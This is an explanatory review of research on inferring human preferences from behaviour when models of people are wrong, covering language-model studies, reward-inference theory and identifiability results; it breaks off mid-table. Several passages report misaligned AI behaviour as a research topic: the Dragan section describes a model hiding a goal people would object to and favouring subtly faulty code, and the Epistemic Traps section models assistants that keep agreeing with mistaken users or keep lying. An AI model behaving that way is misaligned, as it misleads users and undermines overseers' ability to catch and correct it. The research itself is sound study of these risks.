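### Whether newer models predict people better

Newer models have replaced all five of these, but later studies don't show steady progress towards human behaviour. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave the same risky choices to 20 models and 360 people. Models trained to reason through mathematical problems, such as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose almost exactly as an expected-value maximiser would, with correlations of 0.86 to 1, compared with 0.14 for people. Conversational models were less rational, but no leading model of either kind had a correlation above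 0.42 with people.

Ge and colleagues tested only three pairs of gambles, on which people depart unusually far from expected value, so the gap may be smaller for other choices. Their test also had the models make their own choices rather than predict other people's. Choosing and predicting may be related, since GPT-4o was nearly as rational when Liu and colleagues told it to act as a participant (0.90) as when it predicted one.

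Other tests give a more mixed picture. In a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, Bini, Jin and colleagues (2026) found that more advanced models gave more humanlike answers to questions about preferences, but often gave rational answers to questions about beliefs. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) describes models standing in for people in business experiments, including one about forecasting the next day's demand. People reacted far too strongly to the latest figure when demand was stable, and slightly too weakly when it was unstable. The models made both mistakes but reacted less than people in each case, so they were closer than people to the best forecast when demand was stable and further from it when demand was unstable.

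In standard economic games, the models also share money more fairly and cooperate more often than people do, according to *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026). A selfish rational player would keep the money, so "too rational" doesn't fully describe the error.

*SimBench* (2025) tests predictions directly, using 20 datasets of human responses. A score of 100 means a model predicts exactly how answers are distributed, and 0 means it does no better than assuming every answer is equally common. The best of 45 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8. Most scored below 20, and ten scored below zero.

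### Simulated customers who are too easy to help

Developers often test customer-service programs on language models that play the customer. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) checked how realistic these simulated customers are by giving 31 of them and 451 people the same 165 tasks, such as changing a flight or returning an order. They scored each simulator from 0 to 100 on how closely its behaviour, success rate and ratings of the service matched people's. The best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another.

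The simulated customers were too cooperative. A real customer might open with a first name and a vague request, but a simulator often gave the full name, email address, order number and date all at once. Of GPT-4o's messages, 49 per cent were polite and 1 per cent were short, compared with 15 per cent and 29 per cent of people's messages. When something went wrong, simulators politely tried another approach instead of complaining as people did. The program being tested completed 63.6 per cent of tasks with real people and up to 77.8 per cent with simulated ones.

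More capable models were not reliably more realistic. GPT-5.1 scored 73.5 and GPT-4o scored 71.2. When Zhou and colleagues told one model how people differ from simulators, some of its habits became more humanlike, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6. The people in this study were also playing a role, so real customers with their own money at stake might be even harder to imitate.

A program that learns from such simulators could treat users as if they state everything they want. It would then take a missing detail as a sign that the user doesn't care about it, when the user may just not have thought to mention it.

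### Learning one traveller's preferences

A model that misunderstands people in general might still learn about a particular user by watching them. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested this with simulated travellers who cared to different degrees about price, duration, stops and departure time. In each of five rounds, the model recommended one of three flights and then saw which one the traveller preferred. The researchers compared it with an ideal observer that uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of every possible set of preferences. The table shows how often each recommended the right flight from new sets of three, where guessing would be right a third of the time.

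| | After one round | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% |
| People | 39% | 47% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| Gemma trained on the right answers | 50% | 61% |
| Gemma trained on the ideal observer's guesses | 57% | 76% |
| Ideal observer | 58% | 81% |

The untrained models learned little after the first round, and giving them 30 rounds didn't help much. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* explains that models often fall back on simple rules, such as assuming everyone wants the cheapest option.

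The ideal observer's guesses were often wrong, especially early on, but training on them worked better than training on the right answers. A right answer given after one round may depend on preferences the traveller hasn't revealed yet. The ideal observer's guess shows what the evidence so far supports.

Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, used a simple predictor to read each trained Gemma version's estimate of the traveller's preferences from its internal activity. They then worked out which flight that estimate would justify. The version trained on the ideal observer's guesses used its estimate about as well as it could. The version trained on right answers had a less accurate estimate and didn't use all the information in it when recommending flights. When the researchers replaced this estimate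 with the other version's, the recommendations improved but still fell short.

These results come from small models and travellers who always pick the flight they like best. A single mistaken choice could badly mislead an observer that learns to expect such consistency.

### Dragan's argument about knowledge and training

Anca Dragan, a Berkeley researcher who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, thinks that the main worry about machines misunderstanding what people want has changed. In a 2024 talk, *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, she recalled that in about 2015, researchers feared a robot told to clean a room would lack the common sense to leave an elaborate house of cards alone. Today, she said, if someone describes the scene to Gemini, it will answer that the person probably cares about the house of cards.

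Dragan worries that models are still trained to maximise a reward function learned from human feedback, rather than to act on this knowledge. Suppose a coding model gets good feedback whenever engineers put its code into use. The learned reward may then favour code that gets used, including code with subtle faults that reviewers miss, over code that does what people want. The model may be able to predict that people would object to those faults, but the reward gives it no incentive to act on that prediction.

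A system trained with RLHF can contain two models of human behaviour. The model it learns from text may be rich enough to account for people approving of things they later regret. But the reward is usually learned using the Boltzmann formula, which treats that approval as a slightly noisy report of what the person wants.

According to Dragan, a model that pursues a goal people don't share may be more dangerous if it predicts that they would object, because it then has an incentive to hide what it is doing. A model that writes as much code as possible because it wrongly infers that people want this has no such incentive, so people can notice and correct it. The argument holds only if a model can pursue a goal coherently in unfamiliar situations, which Dragan treats as a central point of disagreement about the risk.

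Developers could ask the model what people want and train it on the answer. Dragan finds this promising but doubts that the answers are stable enough. In her example, a model was asked whether, if really improving people's lives were very costly, it would do something that only made them think they were happy. The model answered no when asked for a yes or no followed by an explanation, saying the happiness would be fake, but it answered yes when asked only for a yes or no. Since the explanation came after the answer, the request for one seems to have been enough to change the answer, unless the difference was chance.

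### Whether answers still shift with wording

Dragan's example is a single anecdote, but Ge and colleagues ran a similar comparison on gambles. They asked models for a choice alone, a choice with a one-sentence reason, or a choice with a short mathematical justification. Conversational models' choices often changed with the type of answer requested, the order of the options, and whether the problem described gains or losses. Reasoning models' choices changed little, so for gambles the problem is much smaller in some newer models. But a model can calculate a gamble's expected value each time, which it can't do for a question about fake happiness.

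Context still strongly affects models' choices when there is no formula to apply. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, had 12 models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, choose between standard and premium versions of products after reading a sentence or two about each purchase. On average, models were more than twice as likely to choose the premium version when the text suggested pleasure as when it suggested practical need. Describing the purchase as a small treat had the largest effect. Paying with a gift card instead of from a current account raised premium choices by 36 per cent, although the buyer could keep any unspent money either way. Larger models and step-by-step reasoning didn't reliably reduce these effects.

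The added text can carry information, so this isn't quite the instability Dragan described. Someone who mentions a treat may well want the better jam. People's choices shift in the same direction, and under the theory the researchers were testing, this is because a treat makes people care more about quality and less about price. In the ten models where the researchers could measure this, both changes appeared in only 26 per cent of combinations of model and context. The models often made the humanlike choice without weighing price and quality as people are thought to.

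*Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025) reports that GPT-4o and o1-mini predicted people's lottery choices less accurately when asked in Chinese than in English, even though Chinese was closer to the participants' everyday language.

### Innocent reasons for a late reply

Language models could still avoid some of the mistakes that simpler programs make, because they can consider explanations that a simpler program may not represent, such as a broken coffee machine or a closed café. *From Weights to Words* (2026) reports that language models reliably give reasonable explanations for a choice they are shown.

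But how much an explanation changes the conclusion depends on how probable it is. Suppose a user asks a model about a friend's late reply, and the model lists four innocent reasons: a busy week, a dead phone, a forgotten message and a wish to answer properly. In the earlier example, 20 per cent of friends are indifferent and reply slowly 90 per cent of the time. If the model gives each innocent reason a 2.5 per cent chance of delaying a keen friend, they add up to 10 per cent, and the probability of indifference is 69 per cent, the same as for the observer who underestimated innocent delays. If it gives the same four reasons a 12.5 per cent chance each, they add up to 50 per cent, and the probability of indifference falls to 31 per cent.

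The model also has to account for the possibility that one busy week delayed several replies. Similarly, a model may mention procrastination as a reason for Alice's unfinished paper and still infer that she doesn't care, because it predicts that people who care will start on time.

None of these studies tested models on late replies, so it isn't clear which way models would err. A model that expects people to act for good reasons may read too much into the delay. One that expects people to be as fair and cooperative as models are in economic games may excuse the friend too readily.

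## What the cases share, and how much damage a wrong model does

In all the cases so far, the observer sees the action correctly but misses its cause.

| What the person does | Cause the observer misses | Wrong inference | Does more data help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies late all week | A busy week | Is indifferent | Only from other weeks |
| Takes a long time to choose a jacket | A long table of sizes | Prefers the scarf | No, the table slows every visit |
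| Puts off a paper for eight days | Too much weight on today's effort | Doesn't care about the paper | Partly, once she finishes it |
| Does dull work for 99 days | A goal on day 100 | Enjoys the work | Only if it covers day 100 |
| Walks to a closed café | Not knowing the hours | Wanted a walk | A little, once she knows the hours |
| Approves a clip of a robot hand | A misleading camera angle | Likes a hand that hides the object | Only from another angle |
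| Defends Castro in a debate | A coach who assigned the side | Supports Castro | Only if the debater also speaks freely |
| Stays in a pension plan | Never looking at the form | Wants to save | Partly, if the default changes |
| Buys the £3 peanuts | Not noticing the £1 pack | Likes to pay more | No, it makes the error worse |
| Clicks on infuriating posts | Impulse | Wants more of them | Not if it is only more clicks |
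| Buys phone insurance | Saying yes without thinking | Worries about the phone | No, more sales suggest more worriers |

More of the same data usually leaves the mistake in place or strengthens it. New data helps when the situation has changed, for example when the busy week is over or the woman has read the sign on the café door.

Some of these errors weaken an inferred preference. A late reply makes a keen friend seem less keen, and a paper that Alice keeps postponing seems to matter less to her than it does. Others reverse a preference, as when only the jacket's page is slow to read, or when a thrifty shopper overlooks the cheapest pack and looks like a spender. Errors can also invent a preference, such as a taste for walks or for robot hands that hide objects. A few exaggerate a real one, such as the belief that someone who emails on a Saturday wants an answer that day.

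An observer who misses a cause of someone's behavior tends to underestimate how strong the person's preferences are if the cause affects every option equally. If it affects only some options, the observer can infer the reverse of what the person prefers. Observers tend to invent a preference when they have ruled out the real cause and still need a motive. An assistant that underestimates a preference does too little about it, one that reverses a preference works against the person, and one that invents a preference does things the person didn't want.

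### What happens with unlimited data

With a correct model, an observer gets closer to the truth as data accumulate, unless several explanations predict exactly the same behaviour. With a misspecified model, the observer settles on the candidate whose predictions come closest to what people do. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

gap = sum over all actions of P(action) × log(P(action) / predicted P(action))

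P(action) is how often the person really takes the action. The gap is zero only if the predictions are exactly right.

The broken coffee machine made someone who prefers coffee drink tea on seven mornings out of ten. The observer considers two candidates, a preference of one unit for tea and a preference of one unit for coffee. With β = 1, the first predicts tea on 73 per cent of mornings and the second on 27 per cent, so their gaps are 0.002 and 0.40. The tea preference is wrong but predicts much better, and each further morning multiplies the odds in its favour by about 1.5 on average. After 30 mornings, the odds are over 160,000 to one.

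### When the observer acts on the mistake

An observer who acts on a wrong belief also affects the evidence it gets next. The feed that kept showing gossip did this, but dividing clicks by the number of posts shown would have corrected the error. *Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes a mistake that can survive even when the learner counts everything correctly.

In their example, an AI assistant can agree with a user who is wrong or give an honest correction, and the user then approves or disapproves. The assistant's model has a single number, θ. It assumes that users approve of agreement with probability θ and of honesty with probability 1 − θ, so it can't represent users who usually approve of both. If the assistant agrees in a share s of its answers, the best-fitting value is:

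θ = s × (approval rate for agreement) + (1 − s) × (1 − approval rate for honesty)

Suppose users approve of agreement 60 per cent of the time and of honesty 80 per cent of the time. An assistant that always agrees estimates θ at 0.6, so it expects users to approve of honesty only 40 per cent of the time and keeps agreeing. An assistant that is always honest estimates θ at 0.2 and stays honest. Each habit produces evidence that seems to justify it. Economists call this situation a Berk–Nash equilibrium.

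A little experimenting doesn't correct the assistant's mistake. If it gives honest answers a tenth of the time, users approve of 80 per cent of them, but the best-fitting θ is still 0.56, so agreement still looks better. Honesty would look better only if the assistant were honest more than a quarter of the time. If users approve of each kind of answer less than half the time, the assistant switches back and forth, because whichever kind it is giving looks worse than the other. Honesty is the only lasting outcome if users approve of it more than half the time and of agreement less than half the time. An assistant that estimated a separate approval rate for each kind of answer would learn to be honest whenever users approved of honesty more often than agreement.

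A learner may also be unable to represent how large a risk is. In another of Xu and colleagues' models, an assistant chooses between honesty and a lie that users may discover. Suppose honesty is worth 6 to it, a successful lie 10 and a discovered lie −10. Lying is then the better choice only if the risk of discovery is below 20 per cent. The true risk is 30 per cent, but the assistant can't represent any risk above 15 per cent, so it goes on lying however often users catch it. A higher true risk wouldn't stop it, but a large enough penalty for discovered lies would.

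Xu and colleagues report that experiments with six families of language models matched their predictions. This doesn't show that those models hold such simple beliefs, since other mechanisms could produce similar behaviour.

People can also get stuck with a wrong belief about someone. A person who decides that a friend is indifferent and stops writing will get no more replies that could correct it.

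### Which mistakes do no harm

Some mistakes about people don't matter. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) worked out exactly which ones the three standard models can tolerate. Their analysis assumes unlimited data, so the observer knows how often the person takes each action in each situation.

As before, f is the observer's model and g is the true link. The model f is robust to the difference between them if, whenever f produces the same behaviour from a reward function R₁ as g does from R₂, so that f(R₁) = g(R₂), the two reward functions are equivalent, meaning that they amount to the same preferences. The definition also requires that f would give a reward function equivalent to the true one if f were correct, and that g never produces behaviour that f rules out.

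Skalse and Abate use two standards for whether two reward functions are equivalent. The weaker requires them to have the same best plans, and the stricter requires them to rank all plans in the same order.

| Observer's model | Errors that preserve the best plans | Errors that preserve the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | None | None |
| Boltzmann rationality | Any, if the person sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | A wrong β |
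| Maximum causal entropy | Some, but they are hard to describe simply | A wrong weight on randomness |

Suppose a person likes tea best, then coffee, then water. They choose tea half the time, water 30 per cent of the time because the tap is nearby, and coffee 20 per cent of the time. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality correctly infers that tea is the favourite but wrongly ranks water above coffee, a mistake that does harm only when there is no tea.

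The condition for Boltzmann rationality is easy to meet, but several of the cases fail it. Alice relaxes on eight days out of nine although starting early would be best for her, and the person with the broken coffee machine usually drinks tea. When people most often do something other than what is best for them, even the weaker standard does not protect the observer from wrong inferences.

None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount rate or to wrong dynamics (mistakes about what each action leads to). Skalse and Abate presumed that a nearly correct discount rate would still give a similar reward function, but left the question for later work.

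### How small errors can have large effects

In 2024, Skalse and Abate showed that this presumption can fail. They replaced the yes-or-no standard with a distance between reward functions. The distance is 0 if two functions rank all plans in the same order, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 if they are unrelated. It gives an upper limit on how much a person could lose, relative to what is at stake for them, if a program pursued the wrong function.

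They proved that for any two different discount rates, however close, the inferred reward function can be at least about 0.5 from the true one. This holds for all three standard models in any environment where actions affect what happens next.

An example adapted from their appendix shows why. A person can join a club that pays a welcome bonus now and charges a fee next year, or stay out, which is worth 1 to them. The bonus is worth 190 and the fee costs 200. The person gives next year 95 per cent of this year's weight, so the value of joining is:

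190 − 0.95 × 200 = 0

With β = 1, the person stays out 73 per cent of the time. The observer sees this but assumes that next year gets 96 per cent of this year's weight. A bonus of 192 and a fee of 200 then fit the behaviour perfectly, because 192 − 0.96 × 200 is also 0. A program that uses these values with the correct weight of 95 per cent calculates that joining is worth 192 − 190 = 2, so it signs the person up, although they would be better off staying out.

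A bonus and fee of 0 would have fitted the behaviour equally well and done no harm. With the right discount rate, every pair of values that fits would lead to the same decision. With a slightly wrong rate, pairs that fit equally well can lead to different decisions, some of them harmful.

Skalse and Abate proved a similar result for observers who are wrong about the dynamics. They describe a walker on a grid where the floor may be slippery. One reward function gives 1 for any step to the right, while another gives −1 for a step straight to the right and 2 for a diagonal one. On a slippery floor, someone who tries to go right is equally likely to move straight or along either diagonal, so both functions give an average of 1. An observer who thinks the floor is firm will conclude that the walker likes stepping straight to the right, even if the second function is the true one and the walker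 dislikes it.

Small changes in behaviour can also mislead an observer. With β = 1, someone who values tea 0.02 above coffee chooses tea 50.5 per cent of the time, and someone with the opposite preference chooses it 49.5 per cent of the time. Their behaviour is almost the same, but the distance between their preferences is 1. Excluding reward functions with very small values doesn't solve the problem, because large values can cancel out, as the club's bonus and fee do.

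This person hardly cares which drink they get, so the mistake does them little harm. Wrong discount rates and dynamics are more worrying because they can mislead an observer about strong preferences too. In all these results, though, one bad pair of reward functions is enough to make a model fail, however unlikely the pair. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that an observer who knows which reward functions are plausible may do better. They still consider the results a serious challenge to learning preferences from behaviour, and recommend checking learned reward functions carefully and combining behaviour with other kinds of data.

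### When better models give better answers

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They measured the model's error by the gap defined above, and the inferred reward's error by the squared difference between its numbers and the true ones.

Hong and colleagues first showed that when actions vary continuously, like the setting of a dial, an arbitrarily small difference between the model and the person can cause an error of more than half the largest possible one. Suppose, for example, that a person chooses a number between 0 and 1. The observer sees them choose 1 and infers that they like high numbers. In fact they like low numbers, but have an extreme bias toward a tiny range next to 1. The range is so narrow that the model describes the person almost perfectly, except for the one action the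 observer saw. Hong and colleagues consider such a contrived bias unlikely in practice.

They then proved that under two assumptions, the error stays in proportion to the gap:

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) × average gap

The first assumption is that exactly one reward function fits the data best. The second is strong log-concavity, which means that as the unknown reward value rises, the logarithm of each action's probability must curve downwards everywhere, by at least an amount c. An action that has become less likely as the value rises can't become more likely again. Even sensible behaviour can violate this second assumption. In one small maze, going up is best if a certain reward value is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

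The limit depends heavily on c. For a choice between tea and coffee with β = 1, c is about 0.1 if the drinks' values can differ by at most 2 units, so the limit is about 19 times the gap. If they can differ by as much as 5 units, the limit is about 300 times the gap. Suppose the person with the broken coffee machine values coffee 2 units more than tea. The gap is then about 0.9, and 19 times that is about 17, but the largest possible squared error is only 16. The guarantee would therefore rule nothing out in this case, even if its assumptions held.

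Hong and colleagues also derived upper limits on the gap itself. These limits grow in proportion to the error in the discount rate or the dynamics, and they can be very loose. With five actions, rewards of up to 3, and discount rates of 0.97 and 0.98, the limit is 500.

### Tests with simulated and real people

In Hong and colleagues' experiments, the error grew much more gradually than these loose limits suggest. In one set, simulated people crossed a grid with lava, a distant goal and a nearer stopping point with a smaller reward. Each move had a 30 per cent chance of taking them in a direction they hadn't chosen. Some underestimated this chance and headed for the goal too often, while others were short-sighted and settled for the stopping point. The observer assumed they had neither bias and tried to infer how much the goal was worth. The error in the inferred reward rose gradually as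 the biases grew.

The researchers found the same pattern in Lunar Lander, a game in which a player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The observer had to infer the pad's location from how the player flew. Simulated players either misjudged the power of the engines or were still learning the game.

Ten real people also played a version of the game. They tended to underestimate gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate them, then gradually changed the observer's model from near-perfect play to this imitation. The inferred location became more accurate as the model improved, and there was no sign that a small remaining error in the model could ruin the inference.

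This is encouraging, but the researchers improved the model by mixing in a copy of the behaviour it was meant to explain. People who build models of behaviour can't correct them this directly, and fixing one error may leave another. The observer also had to infer only one number in each experiment.

### Why the two sets of results don't conflict

Skalse and Abate ask what could go wrong for any reward function, including those an observer can't tell apart by watching behaviour. Hong and colleagues assume that one reward function fits best, which excludes the club example, where many pairs of values fit equally well. They also average over the data a person is likely to produce, and count only errors in situations the person reaches.

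The two groups also measure errors differently. Suppose an observer infers that someone values tea 0.01 above coffee when the person actually values it 0.01 below. Hong and colleagues would count this as a tiny error because the numbers are so close. Skalse and Abate would count it as the largest possible error because the order is reversed. They criticise the numerical measure for this reason, and argue that most real problems have more than one reward function that fits best. Hong and colleagues acknowledge both limitations.

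A better model of people is therefore worth using, even if it isn't perfect, when a program needs to learn one number, such as the location of a landing pad. It isn't guaranteed to help when a program has to learn everything a person cares about and apply it in new situations.

### When irrational behaviour reveals more

A bias in someone's behaviour can even help an observer who understands it. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with eight kinds of bias or noise, including short-sightedness, optimism and loss aversion. They measured how much probability an observer gave to the true reward function after watching each person. In small, randomly generated environments, every kind except the one based on loss aversion could reveal more about the reward function than perfectly rational behaviour, if the observer knew its type and strength.

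In a driving simulation, a driver has to merge into traffic, and the observer tries to infer which of four reward functions the driver has. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges between two cars whichever reward function they have, so the observer learns almost nothing. A driver who plans only three steps ahead goes off the road to overtake if they care enough about speed. On a logarithmic average, the observer gave the true reward function a probability of 50 per cent for the short-sighted driver and 25 per cent for the driver who planned further ahead, which is no better than guessing.

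Random slips can be informative too, because how often someone picks the worse drink shows how strong their preference is.

These benefits depend on the observer having the right model. Chan and colleagues found that an observer that assumes Boltzmann rationality when people have other biases can reach worse conclusions than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its prior. In one example, a person takes a small reward nearby because they don't look far enough ahead to see a larger one. The observer assumes they saw both and infers that the distant reward isn't worth much more to them.

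The observer's choice of model mattered far more than the kind of bias the person had, but the model didn't always need to be exact. Knowing the type of bias but not its strength was often much better than assuming Boltzmann rationality. Even confusing two forms of short-sightedness, such as a low weight on the future and a fixed planning horizon, did less harm than ignoring short-sightedness.

All the people in this study were simulated, and each had only one bias. Real people may be short-sighted, optimistic and tired at once, and an observer would first have to find out which biases matter.

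### Mistaking someone who acts for someone who teaches

People who know that someone is learning from them may choose actions that make their preferences clear. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) asked whether it is worse to mistake ordinary behaviour for teaching or teaching for ordinary behaviour.

In their example, a robot watches a person to find out whether it may walk on the grass. If the grass is allowed, an ordinary walker is equally likely to use the grass or the pavement, but a teacher walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. The robot starts with even odds that the grass is forbidden, then sees the person use the pavement. Its estimate of the chance that the grass is forbidden rises to 67 per cent if it assumes an ordinary walker and to 100 per cent if it assumes a teacher.

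A robot that mistakes a teacher for an ordinary walker is too cautious but still favors the right conclusion. The reverse mistake can make it certain of something false, which will happen in one case out of four if the grass is allowed half the time.

Milli and Dragan proved that mistaking ordinary behaviour for teaching is never the better of the two errors, as long as the person and the robot want the same result. The proof compares each error with a robot that correctly treats ordinary behaviour as ordinary:

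- A teacher chooses actions that help a robot with this assumption, so the robot does at least as well with a teacher as with an ordinary person.
- With an ordinary person, this assumption is the best one the robot can make, so assuming a teacher can't improve the result.

They also used data from 60 people who had moved through a grid with three colours of tile, each either safe or costly. Some earned points only for their own moves, while others knew that a learner would watch them and that they would also earn the learner's points. A program tried to infer which colours were safe. It did better with people who were just playing when it assumed ordinary behaviour. The same assumption also worked slightly better for people who were trying to teach, but that difference was not statistically significant.

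One reason is that people told to teach don't all do so in the way the model expects. The teaching model was a better description than the ordinary one for only 70 per cent of them. In simulations with this mixture, the accuracy of the program that assumed teaching fell to 90 per cent, too small a drop to explain its poor results with real people. A model that combined both kinds of behaviour predicted the teachers' moves much better, but it didn't help the program infer which tiles were safe.

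Milli and Dragan proved that a model can predict behaviour better and still be worse for inferring preferences. Their numbers can be illustrated with nine people in a café. Three want tea, but one of them orders water. Six want coffee, but two of them order water. The others order what they want. Model A correctly predicts that a third of each group orders water. Model B instead predicts that two thirds of those who want coffee order water. The nine orders are four times as probable under model A as under model B.

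An observer then uses each model to infer what all nine people want, starting with even odds for each person. The observer gives the correct set of answers a probability of 12.5 per cent with model A and 14.8 per cent with model B. Model B does better because it treats an order for water as a sign of wanting coffee, and most of these people want coffee. The even odds don't reflect that, so model B's error partly cancels the error in the starting odds. If the observer knew that two thirds of the customers wanted coffee, model A would do better, with 14.8 per cent against 12.8.

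## Whether a system can learn how people err, or should ask them

An observer who knows how someone errs can learn a lot from their mistakes, but someone has to supply that knowledge. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2015 that even with unlimited data, it is hard for a program to learn both people's biases and what they want.

### What unlimited data leaves out

Christiano imagines a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and a computer with unlimited power to analyse it. The task is to find any reasonable description of what the person wants. For Alice, who left her paper until the last of nine days, the table would show what she would do with every possible deadline, reward and reminder, but not whether any of her days off was a mistake.

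Researchers usually improve a model by making its predictions more accurate. A program that predicted Alice perfectly could imitate her, including her delays. To help her do better, it would also need a way to determine which of her actions to correct, and accurate predictions don't provide one. The prediction that she will relax on Tuesday is equally accurate whether the program treats relaxing as a lapse or a preference.

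Christiano accepts that simple models of error work in narrow tasks where people are nearly rational, such as driving from one place to another. He doubts these models would work for designing a city or running a company. He also thinks that describing all the ways people fall short of acting rationally is unlikely to be easier than describing human behaviour as a whole.

### Why any preference can fit any behaviour

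Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turned this worry into a theorem. They call the link between what a person wants and what they do a planner, which includes all of the person's reasoning, habits and biases. If p is the planner, R the reward function and π the person's behaviour in every situation, a pair of p and R explains the behaviour whenever:

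p(R) = π

For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner (a rule that turns reward functions into behaviour) produces that behaviour from that reward function. One such planner produces the same behaviour whatever the reward function is. So even complete knowledge of a person's behaviour doesn't rule out any preference. A program can't play safe either, because whatever it does, the person's loss would be at least half the largest possible loss under some reward function.

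When too many explanations fit, a common remedy is to prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair. Suppose Ben drinks tea at breakfast, reads in the evenings and keeps putting off a call to the dentist. Each pair in the table predicts everything he does.

| | What Ben wants | How he chooses |
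|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 point for whatever he does, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the most points |
| Anti-rational | −1 point for whatever he does, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the fewest points |
| Indifferent | 0 points for everything | Follows fixed habits |

An assistant that believed Ben was rational would help him avoid the dentist forever. If it believed he was anti-rational, it would take away his tea and books, and if it believed he was indifferent, it would have no reason to do anything. Most people would say that Ben likes tea and reading, wants healthy teeth and is putting off an unpleasant call.

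Any pair that fits Ben's behaviour must contain enough information to reproduce it. The pairs in the table contain little else, because a few lines of code can turn a description of his behaviour into any of them. So they are about as simple as an explanation can be, provided the programming language can express basic operations briefly.

The sensible explanation has to include more, such as how strongly Ben avoids unpleasant calls. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring, where an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of someone's social security number, changes how much they will pay for something. A full explanation would have to include the size of this effect and the reason it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. They argue that any sensible explanation will be longer than the ones in the table, but they don't prove it because nobody has a formal definition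 of "sensible".

A proof shows that reversing both halves of an explanation, what a person wants and how they pursue it, barely changes its length, so an observer can't tell a person's preferences from their reverse by picking the simplest explanation. If Ben wants healthy teeth and is bad at pursuing them, an equally good explanation is that he wants bad teeth and is bad at pursuing those in exactly the opposite way.

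### What experiments can add

A program could also change a person's situation and see how they respond. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) recommends this because a passive observer can't distinguish a biased person from an unbiased one whose environment is scaled differently. Suppose one gambler stands to lose £10 on an even bet but counts losses double, and another stands to lose £20 and counts losses normally. Both will bet only for a prize of at least £20, so an observer who doesn't know how much each could lose can't tell them apart. If the observer adds £10 to each possible loss, the biased gambler will want at least £40 and the unbiased one at least £30.

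This works only if the biased gambler keeps counting losses double when the stakes change. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem allows a planner to behave in any way in each new situation, so even experiments need an assumption about what stays the same.

### How people manage to read each other

People often infer each other's preferences from behaviour well enough to get along. Armstrong reconciles this with the theorem by arguing that people share assumptions they did not get from observing behaviour. In *Humans interpreting humans*, he points out that most people would agree that someone who turns red, shouts and throws a punch is probably angry, or that a drunk person is worse at carrying out long-term plans. The person who threw the punch would usually agree too. Armstrong thinks this is because people evolved similar mental machinery and use it to interpret both themselves and others.

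*Figuring out what Alice wants* applies this to a poker game between another Alice and a man called Bob. When Alice calls Bob's bet, she may want his money and expect to win, or want Bob himself and expect to lose. An observer could look for clues in how she responds when he flirts, what she tells her friends, or what she does after glimpsing his cards. Armstrong argues that these clues work only because the observer assumes Alice is like other people. A very strange agent could want Bob and still act, in every situation, exactly like someone who wants money, so its behaviour would not reveal what it wanted.

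This makes Armstrong fairly optimistic. He calls the problem "impossible in theory, but doable in practice", because a program could extract the assumptions people already use and apply them to anyone. A commenter objected that these assumptions are as hard to identify as preferences are. Armstrong agreed that they are no easier but thought neither task was hopeless, since researchers could study the brain as well as behaviour, and two minds that act identically can work differently. The commenter expected most neuroscientists to say this would not be possible within ten years.

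The commenter also pointed out that people can misread each other. If everyone thinks a person wants one thing when that person would choose another after reflection, a program that copies everyone's assumptions will make the same mistake. Ordinary human assumptions led the callers to blame a slow phone line on the other person's character, and led the readers to take an assigned essay on Castro as sincere. Language models already seem to have picked up one such assumption, that people are more rational than they are.

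Shared assumptions are probably good enough to rule out an anti-rational Ben. They are less reliable for estimating how often a keen friend replies late or how many students would write an essay they disagree with, and many of the errors in the earlier cases come from such estimates. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently. They also cite a study in which some participants, after hearing an argument, changed their minds about which answer to a gambling puzzle was rational.

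### Training a program to learn biases

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn people's biases with as few assumptions as they could. Their planner was a neural network that predicted how a person would move, given a map and a set of rewards. The program adjusted both the network and the estimated rewards to match the person's behaviour.

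They always assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. Since this doesn't rule out an anti-rational planner, they added one of two further assumptions:

- Some rewards are known. The network first learns how the person plans in tasks where the researchers know what the person wants. The program then keeps the planner fixed and infers the rewards in other tasks.
- The person is close to optimal. The network starts as a copy of a perfect planner, and the program then adjusts it together with the rewards.

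The people were simulated and moved around a grid with seven squares that carried rewards or penalties. Some were unbiased, while others discounted hyperbolically, looked only a short way ahead, or misjudged how likely their moves were to succeed. Each type came with and without random noise, for 12 in total. The researchers compared the learned planners with networks trained to assume that people are optimal or Boltzmann-rational.

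The table's first column of figures shows the share of the best possible reward that a perfect planner would earn by planning with the inferred rewards, averaged over all 12 types. The second shows the share of moves the program predicted correctly for the unbiased, noise-free person when the walls were in new places.

| Program's approach | Reward earned | Moves predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Assumes the person is optimal | 67.0% | 61.3% |
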